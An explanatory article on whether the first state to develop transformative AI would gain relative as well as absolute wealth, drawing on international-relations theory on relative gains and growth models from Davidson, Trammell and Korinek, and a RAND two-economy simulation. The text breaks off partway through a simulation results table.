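# Whether the first state to develop transformative AI gains relative as well as absolute wealth

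## What it means for a state to gain in relative terms

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The state that develops it first would probably become much richer. Economists and security analysts disagree about whether it would also become richer relative to other states.

A state gains in absolute terms when its own output, income or wealth rises, and in relative terms when its ratio to a rival or its share of the world's total rises. Suppose two states each produce 100 units of output a year. If both grow tenfold, each ends at 1,000 and neither gains relative to the other. If the state that had the technology first instead grows fiftyfold, to 5,000, while its rival still grows tenfold, the rival is as rich as in the first case but produces only a fifth as much as the other state.

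If the change takes twenty years, tenfold growth works out at about 12 percent a year and fiftyfold growth at about 22 percent. With steady growth rates g₁ and g₂, the ratio R between two economies after t years is

R(t) = R(0) × [(1 + g₁) / (1 + g₂)]ᵗ

so it moves only when the two rates differ. Growth of 22 percent a year in both states would be without precedent, and it would leave the ratio where it was. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, has the same point with real countries: if the American economy is eight times the British one and both grow at the same exponential rate, it stays eight times as large. (The gap in dollars does widen. Eight against one is a gap of 7, and eighty against ten is a gap of 70, which may matter to a government that counts its rival's ships.)

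A state can also gain relative wealth while losing absolute wealth. If a costly contest reduces one state's wealth from 100 to 80 and the other's from 100 to 40, the first state is a fifth poorer than before but is now twice as rich as the other. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, raises this possibility about a race between the United States and China to build dominant AI.

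### AGI, leaders and followers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the economically valuable work that humans can do, though some definitions are stricter than others. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report for the American research institute RAND, cites two. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", while the economists Korinek and Suh define it as AI that can perform every task humans can. RAND's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* uses a narrower test, the ability to do most economically useful *cognitive* work.

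A state's gain in relative wealth depends heavily on whether its AI can do physical work as well as office work. An AI that can do all office work but no physical work still needs people, machines and factories, and most of the world's people and factories are outside any one state. An AI that can also run robots to do the physical work frees its owner from much of that dependence, though not from the need for land, energy and raw materials.

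AGI is defined by what a system can do and transformative AI by its effect on the economy, so a state might have one without the other for some time. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, stresses that AGI would not produce geopolitical dominance by itself. A state would have to apply it to specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and might sometimes fail to do so.

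The leader is the state or bloc that first has transformative AI, and the follower is a rival that has it later. These terms are simplifications. CNAS acknowledges that the arrival of AGI may not be a discrete or observable event, in which case nobody could say exactly when one state took the lead. A state can also be ahead on one measure and behind on another. Sytsma separately tracks the gaps in how capable each side's AI is, how widely its economy uses that AI, and how much hardware it has to run it.

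### Output, income and wealth

People who argue about which state would be "richer" often mean different quantities. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what people and machines produce in a territory in a year, whoever owns the machines. National income is what the territory's residents receive, which is GDP plus the wages, profits and interest they earn abroad, minus what foreigners earn from production at home. Wealth is the value on a given date of everything residents own at home and abroad, minus what they owe to foreigners.

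GDP, national income and wealth can show very different gaps between the same two states. Suppose each state has a GDP of 100 and contains factories, data centers and other capital worth 600, which earn 5 percent a year. If the leader's residents own 400 of the 600 in the follower's territory, they collect 20 a year from it. The two states still have equal GDPs, but the leader's national income is 120 and the follower's is 80, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. The leader's wealth is 1,000 and the follower's is 200, a ratio of 5 to 1.

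GDP, income and wealth measure different advantages, and no single one is the correct measure. GDP best approximates what a government can tax directly or commandeer in a war, because the plant is on its territory. Income determines how much residents can consume and save. Wealth gives its owners influence over what gets built next, although the value of foreign holdings depends on the host government's willingness to honor them. A forecast that the leader's companies will own much of the world's new industry is about wealth, so it is compatible with a forecast about GDP in which most of that industry is located in other countries.

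The sources are not uniform on this. Forethought's argument is about shares of world GDP. Sytsma writes of an "income gap" between leader and follower, but the formula behind it compares output per person:

Δy = ln(y_L) − ln(y_F)

where y_L and y_F are the leader's and the follower's output per head, and ln is the natural logarithm. A gap of 0.69 means that the leader produces twice as much per person, and a gap of 4.6 that it produces a hundred times as much. Output per person is a good guide to living standards and a poor guide to total resources when populations differ. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so at equal output per head its economy would be about four times as large.

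Which of two economies is larger can also depend on the prices used to compare them. The American economy is larger than the Chinese one at market exchange rates but smaller at purchasing-power parity, which corrects for the lower cost of many goods and services in China. Market rates are the better guide to what a state can buy abroad, such as advanced chips, while purchasing-power parity is the better guide to what it can pay soldiers and builders to do at home.

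### One rival or the whole world

A state's ratio to a rival and its share of the world total can move in opposite directions. In the hypothetical world below, total output starts at 100 and grows fivefold in both outcomes.

| | Leader | Follower | Rest of the world | Leader's ratio to follower | Leader's share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25 | 20 | 55 | 1.25 | 25% |
| Third countries grow fastest | 100 | 40 | 360 | 2.5 | 20% |
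| Follower overtakes third countries | 200 | 200 | 100 | 1.0 | 40% |

The ratio of the leader's economy to the follower's rises if the leader outgrows the follower, but the leader's share of the world economy rises only if it outgrows the world as a whole. When third countries grow fastest, the leader's margin over the follower doubles but its share of the world economy falls. When the follower grows fastest, the leader's share rises from 25 to 40 percent but its margin over the follower, its main rival, disappears.

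With only two states, the measures always rise and fall together. A ratio of R gives the leader a share of R / (1 + R), so a ratio of 4 is always a share of 80 percent. Sytsma concedes, in a short essay also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, that the RAND model leaves out third parties and alliances. A two-sided model like this can show whether a leader pulls away from its rival, but not whether Europe, India or the Gulf states pull away from both.

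### Why a state might mind a rival's larger gain

In the opening example, the follower became ten times richer, so why should its government object if the leader did even better? Scholars of international relations debated the general form of this question in the 1980s and early 1990s.

Kenneth Waltz, the main theorist of structural realism, gave the classic reason why states care about relative gains in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No authority stands above states to protect them, so each has to look after its own security, and how two states divide a gain can matter more than its size. Waltz argues that they may therefore pass up large gains for both, so long as each fears "how the other will use its increased capabilities" (quoted on an Open University course page).

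Joseph Grieco turned this into an attack on the liberal institutionalists, who held that international institutions could help states to cooperate in spite of anarchy. They had misunderstood what anarchy does, Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). The institutionalists worried mostly about cheating. On Grieco's account a state may also fear a partner that keeps every promise and simply gets more out of the bargain. He expressed the concern as a utility function:

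U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is the weight the state puts on the gap between them, which is high toward an adversary and low toward an old ally. In the opening example, the follower gains 900 and the leader gains 4,900, so U = 900 − 4,000k for the follower. If k is above 0.225, U is negative and the follower would prefer that neither state had the technology. When gains are this unequal, k can exceed that threshold without an obsessive rivalry.

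In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Duncan Snidal (1991) found that relative-gains concerns impede cooperation between two actors but matter much less when there are more. Suppose that in a world of ten states, A can strike a deal that gives A 3 and B 5. If A and B were the only states, A would fall 2 behind B and might well refuse. With eight other states present, the deal also puts A 3 ahead of each of them, a lead A would give up by refusing. B might still gain 5 from a deal with another state, which would leave A 5 behind B with no gain of its own.

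Snidal's argument probably applies less well to AI than to ordinary trade. He allowed an exception for cases where a few states are the most central actors, and most writing on the geopolitics of AGI focuses on two, the United States and China. If either government cares mainly about the other, its situation is close to the two-actor case, however many other states there are. The argument applies better to other states. A middle-sized state that refused AI from the leader in order to deny the leader revenue would mostly fall behind its own neighbors.

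Robert Powell, also in 1991, explained where the concern comes from. In his model, states care only about their own absolute welfare over time, but they may still fear a partner's larger gain because the partner could use it later to attack them. Whether they do depends on how much they would lose by fighting. If the losses would be small enough to make war a realistic option, unequal gains are a threat and cooperation breaks down. The same states, with the same preferences, can accept unequal gains when war would be too destructive to be worth starting. Sensitivity to relative gains, which is k in Grieco's formula, therefore depends on circumstances and needs to be explained rather than assumed.

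A later commentary, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), recommends Powell's 1991 and 1994 articles and argues that the contrast between absolute and relative gains hides more than it reveals. Its example is the border dispute between China and India. When two states divide a fixed good such as territory, one state's gain is the other's loss, so the outcome is relative whatever the two governments care about. Most of what AI might produce is not fixed in this way, but some of what it needs nearly is, such as this year's supply of advanced chips.

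Powell's condition is the most useful of these tools for AI, because it turns an argument about the psychology of states into one about military technology. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" whose adherents expect the first state with superintelligent AI, far better than the best human minds, to be able to disable its opponents' defenses, perhaps including their nuclear deterrents, with little harm to itself. If that is right, the leader could use force with little to lose, and every relative gain on the way there is alarming. Mateusz doubts that even a great advantage would be enough, and points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States failed despite being far stronger than its opponents. These wars are good evidence that a much stronger state may be unable to remake a weaker one as it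 wishes. But the 2003 invasion of Iraq did remove the government it was aimed at, so a weaker state's government would still have reason to fear a much stronger rival.

### Strategic and economic advantage

*Decisive strategic advantage* is one term for a relative gain so large that the follower cannot undo it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined it in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead, in technology and other respects, with which an actor could achieve "complete world domination". People usually picture a military advantage, but the definition does not require one.

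Sytsma offers *decisive economic advantage* as a companion idea. It is a pattern of competition over time in which feedback between AI capability, its use in the economy and investment makes an early lead grow by itself. The follower's constraints tighten as the leader's loosen, until no policy open to the follower can restore the balance within a strategically relevant period. A large lead is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient. A leader with five times its rival's income does not have a decisive economic advantage if its margin is shrinking, but a leader with a 20 percent margin might if the feedback is strong enough.

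The leader can pull ahead without force by investing, growing and reinvesting, while the follower may also grow, but more slowly. Forethought similarly observes that a country that outgrows all others could reach a decisive strategic advantage without aggression and without breaking any international norm. Sytsma calls the economic version a capacity for dominance, separate from any political intention to use it, and the RAND model tracks incomes but not military power. An economic advantage would become a strategic one only if Powell's condition again held, meaning that the leader could turn its extra resources into coercion on terms it was willing to accept.

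### Three answers

Those who think leads compound expect the leader to use its AI income and its better AI to produce more of both, so that it grows faster than its rivals year after year. Forethought considers this possible if the leader makes a large effort to keep its technology to itself, and it happens in many runs of Sytsma's model.

Others expect leads to shrink, because a follower can copy, buy or steal what the leader had to discover, and so can grow faster. Sytsma's essay gives Britain's early monopoly on machinery and American dominance in semiconductors as examples of leads that eroded this way.

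The leading state could also keep its lead while most of the gains go to others, because competition among AI companies lowers the price of their services and buyers keep the savings. In Forethought's example, German manufacturers take advice from competing American AI systems, keep most of the profit, and build the new machines in Germany.

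## How an early lead could compound

### What a head start is worth

Suppose two economies would be equal if they had started together, but the follower travels the same growth path T years later. If output doubles every D years, the leader's output exceeds the follower's by a factor of

R = 2^(T/D)

The leader's relative advantage therefore depends on how much its economy grows during the head start. If output doubles every 25 years, which is close to the recent pace of the richer economies, a six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 percent richer than the follower. If output doubles every year, the same lead makes it about 41 percent richer. If output doubles every month, the leader becomes 64 times as rich as the follower.

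In a Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest, Tom Davidson guesses that the stock of machines and buildings would double about once a year soon after AGI. Near the limits of technology, he thinks, it might double in weeks. He acknowledges that these numbers are speculative. An early lead might hardly matter at the slower rate, but at the faster one it could become far larger than any previous economic advantage.

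The lead shrinks again if growth slows. With a fixed lag of T years, the ratio between the two economies depends only on how much the leader grew during the last T years. Suppose that each economy's output doubles every month for a year and then goes back to doubling every 25 years, and that the follower starts six months after the leader. At month 12 the leader's output has grown 4,096-fold and the follower's 64-fold, so the ratio is 64. By month 18 the follower's output has also grown 4,096-fold, while the leader's has barely grown since month 12, so the lead is back to 1.4 percent. Such a lead has lasting effects only if the leader uses the interval to take something that the follower cannot get later.

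### Why a larger economy might grow faster

At present a country can turn output into machines, but it cannot easily turn output into workers. Davidson argues that AGI would remove this limit. A country could spend its income on chips and robots that do the work of people, and the extra output would pay for more chips and robots. Added to the feedback that already runs through investment and research, he expects this to make growth superexponential, meaning that the percentage rate of growth itself keeps rising. (He notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.)

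The Forethought essay illustrates this with a hyperbolic curve:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time in years, and k sets how strongly size feeds growth. The curve follows from assuming that a country's growth rate at any moment is k times its output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms. With starting outputs of 60 and 40 and k = 1/6,000, the two economies develop like this:

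| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's growth rate | Follower's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 1.5 | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| 50 | 120 | 60 | 2 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 90 | 600 | 100 | 6 | 10% | 1.7% |
| 99 | 6,000 | 118 | 51 | 100% | 2.0% |

The follower's output and growth rate both almost triple, but its share of the two economies' combined output falls from 40 percent to about 2 percent.

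The two economies in the table are on the same path, 50 years apart. If we run the leader's curve back 50 years from the start of the table, its output is 40. Davidson's result is therefore the lag formula with a doubling time that keeps shrinking, and it has the same weakness. The leader's curve reaches infinity in year 100, which no economy can do, so growth must eventually run into a limit. If both countries face the same limit, the follower reaches it 50 years later and the gap closes. Davidson accepts that a leader at the limits of technology would stop growing and that other countries would then catch up, unless the leader had meanwhile secured a larger share of resources, for example in space.

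### Trading blocs and the more-than-half condition

The curve assumes that each country grows only from its own resources. Countries that trade can draw on one another's output, so Davidson concludes that the relevant unit is the trading bloc. Suppose the leader starts with an output of 40 and three other countries start with 20 each. If nobody trades, the leader outgrows all three. If the other three trade freely with one another, they form an economy of 60, and the table above applies with the roles reversed, so the leader's share falls to 2 percent.

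To outgrow a united rest of the world, a country or bloc therefore has to start with more than half of world output. The United States produces about a quarter. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could take either the United States or China past half, and cites Britain's rising share during the Industrial Revolution as a precedent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, so they would meet the condition if they coordinated.

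The threshold is one half only because k is the same for everyone. Davidson's example gives all countries the new technology at the same time, which leaves out the leader's main advantage. If the leader's AI is better, its k is higher, and it pulls ahead when k times output is larger for the leader than for the rest of the world. A leader with a quarter of world output could outgrow everyone else combined if its k were more than three times theirs. It would have to keep that advantage until its economy was larger than the rest of the world's combined, after which size alone would be enough. How long it could keep the advantage depends mostly on how fast others copy its technology.

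A bloc that had passed half of the world economy might also not hold together. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, nothing stops 26 of the 51 from doing the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer that no bloc forms at all. He finds two replies fairly convincing: a bloc united by an ideology such as democracy may not expect a later split, and within a single country the government can prevent one. The second reply is stronger, but it applies only to a single country, which would find it much harder than an alliance to pass half of the world economy.

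### Growth when machines replace workers

All of this assumes that growth would accelerate. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) argues from history that it might. Growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. One explanation is that more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. This feedback ended in the late nineteenth century, when families in richer countries began to have fewer children. Since about 1900, output per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a steady rate of about 2 percent a year. AI systems that could do research and other work would restore the link between output and the number of workers.

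Economic historians know much less about output in 5000 BCE than in 1950, so the long record is weak evidence by itself. A simple curve fitted to it reaches infinite world output by 2047. The argument from growth theory is better because it also holds in models that economists built to explain the steady growth of the last century.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review revised in 2025, show the mechanism in its simplest form. Today machines and workers mostly complement each other, so adding machines without adding people soon brings little benefit. If machines could do everything that people do, output would instead be

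Y = AK + BL

where K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers, B is output per worker, and A is the number of new machines that a machine can build in a year. If A stays fixed, machines build machines and output grows quickly but at a constant rate. If A rises as well, growth is superexponential: the robots double their numbers in one year and triple them in the next.

But in this equation, a country's growth rate depends on A and on the share of output it invests, not on the size of its economy. If two countries had the same robots and invested the same share of output, the ratio between the sizes of their economies would stay the same even while growth in both accelerated.

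Size matters once research enters the model, because a larger economy can devote more machines to improving A. Trammell and Korinek describe automated research with

g_A ∝ A^(−β) × K^λ

where g_A is the growth rate of technology, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ measures how well research responds to more resources. If machines can do all the work in both production and research, this yields hyperbolic growth like that in Davidson's curve. The larger economy then grows faster, provided that its research mainly improves its own machines. If every improvement reached the follower at once, both would have the same A and the leader's size would bring it no extra growth. Davidson's conclusion therefore needs barriers to the spread of technology as well as accelerating growth.

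AI might automate research well before physical work. In that case, the model produces an explosion only if λ/β is above 1. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that the ratio is about one third for the economy as a whole, which is too low. Estimates for particular technologies are much higher, at about 5 for semiconductors and above 1 for AI software. There could therefore be an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research enough that progress keeps accelerating, while the rest of the economy grows at about its usual pace.

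Even under the low estimate, a temporary surge is possible. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software used computing power as efficiently as the human brain does, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months. The first state to reach this point could advance quickly for a while, but if the surge later faded, other states would catch up.

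### Tasks that resist automation

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones developed the best-known model of what might hold growth back. Output requires many tasks, and each is hard to replace with more of another. Machines can do a fraction b of the tasks, and people have to do the rest. In Trammell and Korinek's version, output is

Y = [b(K/b)^ρ + (1 − b)(L/(1 − b))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

with ρ below zero. The more negative ρ is, the less an abundance of one task makes up for a shortage of another. As machines become extremely abundant, the first term shrinks toward zero and human labor alone limits output. With ρ = −1, the ceiling is

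Y_max = L / (1 − b)²

If machines do 90 percent of tasks, output can reach at most 100 times what the same people would produce without machines. At 99 percent, the limit is 10,000 times. Once output reaches that limit, it grows further only when machines take over more of the remaining tasks. If they take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, the limit rises by about 2 percent a year, similar to growth over the last century.

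The leader can still make a large relative gain despite a bottleneck of this kind. If machines do 95 percent of tasks in the leader's economy and 90 percent in the follower's, the ceilings are 400 and 100 per worker, so the leader can produce four times as much per worker. But the ceiling on total output also depends on the number of workers. A follower with four times the leader's workforce, which is about China's advantage over the United States, could produce as much in total. As long as some essential work needs people, a follower with a larger workforce has an advantage that it would lose under full automation.

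Later papers by Jones, and by Jones and Tonetti, apply the argument to research itself. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, summarizes their argument: steps in the research process that are hard to improve limit how much AI can add, and these "weak links" slow growth even when AI can automate work on both goods and ideas. For example, a laboratory whose AI can design a thousand drugs a day still has to wait for clinical trials. *Bridging Distant Ideas* also reports a reply from Davidson and colleagues, whose model allows explosive growth despite bottlenecks if the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

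Both sides accept that a task machines cannot do becomes more important as everything else gets cheaper, but they disagree about how quickly the last such tasks will disappear. People keep inventing new tasks, so full automation could be further away than it looks. Trammell and Korinek answer that human abilities are finite, so machines that had all of them could do the new tasks too. That is a good argument that automation could eventually be complete, but it leaves the timing open, and a leader needs explosive growth to start while it is still ahead.

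Current models also leave out some of the obstacles. *GATE* (2025), a simulation model of AI automation from the research group Epoch AI, includes tasks that complement one another and inputs in fixed supply. It leaves out, among other things, rules that forbid automating certain occupations. A leader could run into those rules before its rivals, since it would be the first able to replace its doctors or judges.

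### Scarce inputs and construction times

Land, energy and minerals could slow growth even if machines did all the work. If natural resources receive a fixed 5 percent of income and technology improves at a constant rate g_A, the long-run growth rate in Trammell and Korinek's model is

g_Y = g_A / 0.05 = 20 × g_A

Technological progress of 1 percent a year would then support growth of 20 percent a year. That is several times faster than any large rich economy grows now, but the rate is constant, so a six-month lead would make the leader's economy only about 10 percent larger than its follower's.

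Trammell and Korinek doubt that resources will slow growth much in the near future. Resources account for less than 5 percent of income, a share that is not clearly rising, and people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as reaches the Earth in sunlight. If AI also automates research, growth can still be hyperbolic until resources become scarce enough to account for a much larger share of income.

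Construction time could matter sooner. Suppose that a group of factories can turn out a complete copy of itself every month. If each copy starts work at once, the stock doubles about every three weeks. If each copy needs a year of building and fitting out before it produces anything, the growth rate g has to satisfy

g = a × e^(−gτ)

where a is the number of copies per year (here 12) and τ is the construction time in years (here 1). The doubling time is then about four and a half months. A six-month lead that would have made the leader about 400 times as rich now makes it about 2.5 times as rich. Better AI might shorten construction, but it would have to shorten the slowest steps, such as connecting a plant to the grid or waiting for concrete to cure.

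Trammell and Korinek point out that research progress may depend on *learning by doing*, meaning knowledge gained by making and using things at scale. If so, millions of virtual scientists would sometimes have to wait for the real economy to produce the information they need.

### What economists now expect

Most economists do not expect explosive growth in the next quarter of a century. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of economists, AI experts and accurate forecasters about the American economy. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and included 69 economists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title. The median economist expected GDP to grow by 2.5 percent a year both around 2030 and around 2050, which is above typical official and private forecasts of about 2.0 percent for the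 medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run.

The economists made these forecasts even though, on average, they gave a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Karger and colleagues also asked them to forecast growth in a rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, the median economist forecast growth of 3.3 percent around 2030 and 3.5 percent around 2050, and the median AI expert forecast 5.3 percent for 2050. The economists' most common reason for their modest forecasts was that new technologies spread slowly, as electricity and personal computers did. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips and the time it takes to build data centers.

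At growth of 3.5 percent a year, a six-month lead adds 1.7 percent to the leader's relative GDP, and even a five-year lead adds only 19 percent. A leader could gain more if its rival missed the AI boom altogether. The economists put American GDP in 2050 at about $55 trillion in the rapid scenario and $44 trillion in their main forecast, so America's GDP would rise by a quarter relative to that of a rival that got none of the benefit. That would meaningfully shift the balance between two great powers, but it is far short of Davidson's 99 percent of world output.

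These forecasts count somewhat against him, since they are the best evidence of what economists believe and the respondents were given a demanding scenario. But the scenario describes AI that surpasses people at *most* tasks, whereas growth models produce explosive growth when machines can do all, or nearly all, of them. The economists were also unsure, with a typical range of 1 to 7 percent for growth around 2050 in the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

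Other forecasts vary for the same reason. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of a 2026 economic report, examines whether AI could cause a second "Great Divergence" like the one that separated industrial countries from the rest. The estimates it collects of how much AI would raise the level of GDP range from about 1 percent to 45 percent, mostly over ten years, and all assume that AI replaces only part of human labor. For AI that could do every human task, the chapter cites a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which the economy grows by 45 percent *a year*. Even at that rate, a country with a six-month lead would gain only about 20 percent on its rivals.

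Researchers who think full automation is possible disagree about whether it would cause explosive growth. According to Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Davidson's 2021 report tentatively put the chance of growth above 30 percent a year this century at 30 percent, if somebody develops sufficiently advanced AI. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance at about even by 2100, if AI can broadly replace human labor. Trammell and Korinek find no sign yet that growth is accelerating or that machines have become close substitutes for workers, but they add that economic statistics would give little warning of a surge that began inside AI research.

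### Could a small state outgrow the world?

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, thinks Davidson's more-than-half condition is too strict. In a written exchange with Davidson, he argued that China, or perhaps even Israel, could outgrow the rest of the world with a six-month lead in an intelligence explosion. He assumed progress as fast as in *AI 2027*, with no war and no trade embargo. If technology advances at 100 times its normal pace, six months equal 50 years of ordinary progress, and Kokotajlo expects other countries to copy the leader's technology too slowly to catch up.

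On his account, the leading state would first sell software, drugs and other products that only its AI could design. It would spend the proceeds on raw materials and labor, convert its factories to make robots, and use the robots to build better factories. By the time its rivals had comparable AI, it would own more than half of the world's capacity for further growth. It could then stop trading with them and still extend its lead.

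Davidson grants that a six-month gap at this speed would be huge, comparable to having a thousand times as many researchers who also thought faster and better. His doubts are about the physical economy. He expects the rapid improvement of AI software to run out eventually, after which other countries would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. A small state would have to build more than half of the world's useful capital before then. If it started with 1 percent, it would have to multiply its capital about 99-fold just to equal everyone else's. Doing that in six months would mean doubling its capital about every four weeks, which construction delays like those in the factory example would make impossible.

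Kokotajlo does not expect such long delays. He thinks AI would still be improving while the robot industry was being built, so the leader would be far into its industrial expansion before anyone caught up. He puts the probability of a still faster path, in which superintelligent AI designs and builds molecular-scale machines within three months, above 5 percent but below 50 percent. Davidson agrees that it is above 5 percent. Both have little evidence to base their estimates on, because nobody has built an industrial system that copies itself at anything like this speed.

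They also disagreed about the bargaining power of existing companies. ASML, a Dutch firm, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a leader in a hurry would want its help. Davidson thinks ASML could demand a large share of the profits, because it could wait six months and deal with the runner-up instead. Kokotajlo replied that the leader could buy ASML, hire away its employees or pay its suppliers to work for the leader. Davidson answered that rebuilding ASML's production from its suppliers' parts would still take months, which would use up much of a six-month lead.

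A company's success might not make its home state dominant. An AI company in a small country such as Israel would find most of its factory sites abroad. Davidson argues that it would also trade mainly with foreign firms, and that other governments could tax what it produced on their territory. He thinks Israel's economy could outgrow the rest of the world only if the company did so by itself or the government directed the expansion toward Israeli soil.

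Kokotajlo imagined Israel with 5 percent of the world's compute (the chips and data centers on which AI runs) and the United States with more than ten times as much, but he conceded that the Americans would probably catch up quickly with such an advantage. His claim is therefore more plausible for China than for Israel, because a six-month lead in software is easier to keep when the rival does not have ten times the hardware.

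## A two-economy model of temporary and lasting leads

Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed about how long a software lead would last, how quickly the leader could build hardware, and how fast others would copy it. Sytsma's RAND model combines all three in one set of equations. It adds a rival to the single economy modeled earlier in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025). The earlier model showed an absolute gain, with the economy on average about 3.6 times as large in 2045 if it used autonomous AI agents than if it used AI only to assist human workers.

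### Three gaps and an income gap

Each economy makes a single good with capital and labor, and AI can replace human labor perfectly. Output per person is

y = k^α × [X(1 + ηa)]^(1−α)

where k is capital per person, X is the quality of technology, a is the amount of AI labor in use per person, η is the productivity of that AI labor relative to a human's, and α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. Dividing the leader's output by the follower's and taking logarithms gives the income gap:

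Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

Here Δκ is the gap in capital, Δx the gap in technology, and Δz the gap in deployment, meaning how much AI each economy puts to work. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio.

If investment responds immediately to higher productivity, the capital gap and the income gap both equal Δx + Δz, so a leader that is 50 percent more productive is immediately 50 percent richer. If capital adjusts slowly, the same leader is at first only about 33 percent richer and gains the rest as it saves and builds up capital.

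Three equations describe how the gaps change from year to year. The third gap, Δh, is in the hardware that runs AI.

dΔx/dt = φ + λx Δx + β min(Δz, Δh)

dΔz/dt = ξ + ρ Δx + λz Δz − τ max(Δz − Δh, 0)

dΔh/dt = ψ + μ Δy + λh Δh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts for a set number of months and then fades. Each λ is the rate at which a gap changes by itself. Over about five years, copying and catch-up investment halve the gap if λ is −0.14, while the gap doubles if λ is +0.14. A positive λx represents an intelligence explosion, in which the leader's better AI helps it improve AI faster than the follower can.

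The remaining terms link the gaps. Running AI at scale produces data and experience that improve it (β), better AI encourages wider use (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). A country cannot learn from AI it lacks the hardware to run, so β multiplies the smaller of the deployment and hardware gaps. If the deployment gap is larger, τ reduces it.

The model's equations contain only the gaps between the two countries, so hardware counts as "scarce" whenever the leader's lead in using AI exceeds its lead in hardware, even if both countries have spare chips.

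### When a lead grows without an intelligence explosion

Suppose that λx, λz and λh are all negative, so that each gap would close if nothing else were going on. The lead can still grow, because a technology gap widens the deployment gap and a deployment gap widens the technology gap. With plentiful hardware, Sytsma shows that this happens if

βρ > λx λz

With scarce hardware and fast-moving capital, feedback has to pass through income and investment instead, and the lead grows if

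βμ > λx (λh + μ)

In the RAND report's "stable gap" scenario, for example, only the scarcity of hardware keeps the lead from growing. The scenario sets all three λ's at −0.15, with β = 0.2, ρ = 0.4 and μ = 0.05. If hardware is plentiful, the lead grows because βρ (0.08) is greater than λxλz (0.0225). If hardware is scarce, the lead shrinks because βμ (0.01) is less than λx(λh + μ) (0.015).

With plentiful hardware, a technology gap of 0.10 can sustain a deployment gap of 0.10 × 0.4/0.15, or 0.27. That deployment gap can complete the loop by sustaining a technology gap of 0.27 × 0.2/0.15, or 0.36, which is larger than the original gap. With scarce hardware, the same initial technology gap sustains a hardware gap of only 0.05, which sustains a technology gap of 0.07.

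Solving the equations for these values shows that with plentiful hardware the logarithmic income gap would eventually double about every five years, while with scarce hardware it halves about every 32 years. The gap in the "stable" scenario is actually closing, but too slowly to notice much over the 20 years the model covers.

Scarce hardware does not always protect the follower. If μ in this scenario rose from 0.05 to just above 0.064, the leader could use its extra income to buy hardware fast enough for its lead to grow. In Sytsma's "development flywheel" scenario, where β and ρ are both 0.9 and μ is 0.1, the lead grows whether hardware is plentiful or scarce, although each gap by itself would halve in three and a half years. Scarcity in this case protects the leader, because the richer country can afford to add hardware before the poorer one can.

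When hardware is plentiful, slow capital delays the rise in the leader's income but cannot stop a technology lead that is already self-reinforcing.

### Four thousand simulated rivalries

Nobody knows the right values, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times.

| Parameter | Range | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|
| λx, technology gap | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast research knowledge loses value (low end); estimates of a software explosion (high end) |
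| λz, deployment gap | −0.36 to −0.09 | The spread of smartphones |
| λh, hardware gap | −0.37 to −0.10 | Building times for chip plants and data centers |
| β, learning from use | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| ρ, better AI to wider use | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| μ, income to hardware | 0.003 to 0.10 | Recent cloud spending (low end); wartime mobilization (high end) |
| τ, hardware bottleneck | 0.1 to 0.9 | No precedent |

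He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and tested each with fast and slow capital, which makes eight combinations. He classed a run as convergent if the lead tends toward zero. He also counted the runs in which the leader became 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. If the two start with equal incomes, that requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster.

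| Head start | Convergent, fast capital | Convergent, slow capital | Hundredfold gap, fast capital | Hundredfold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
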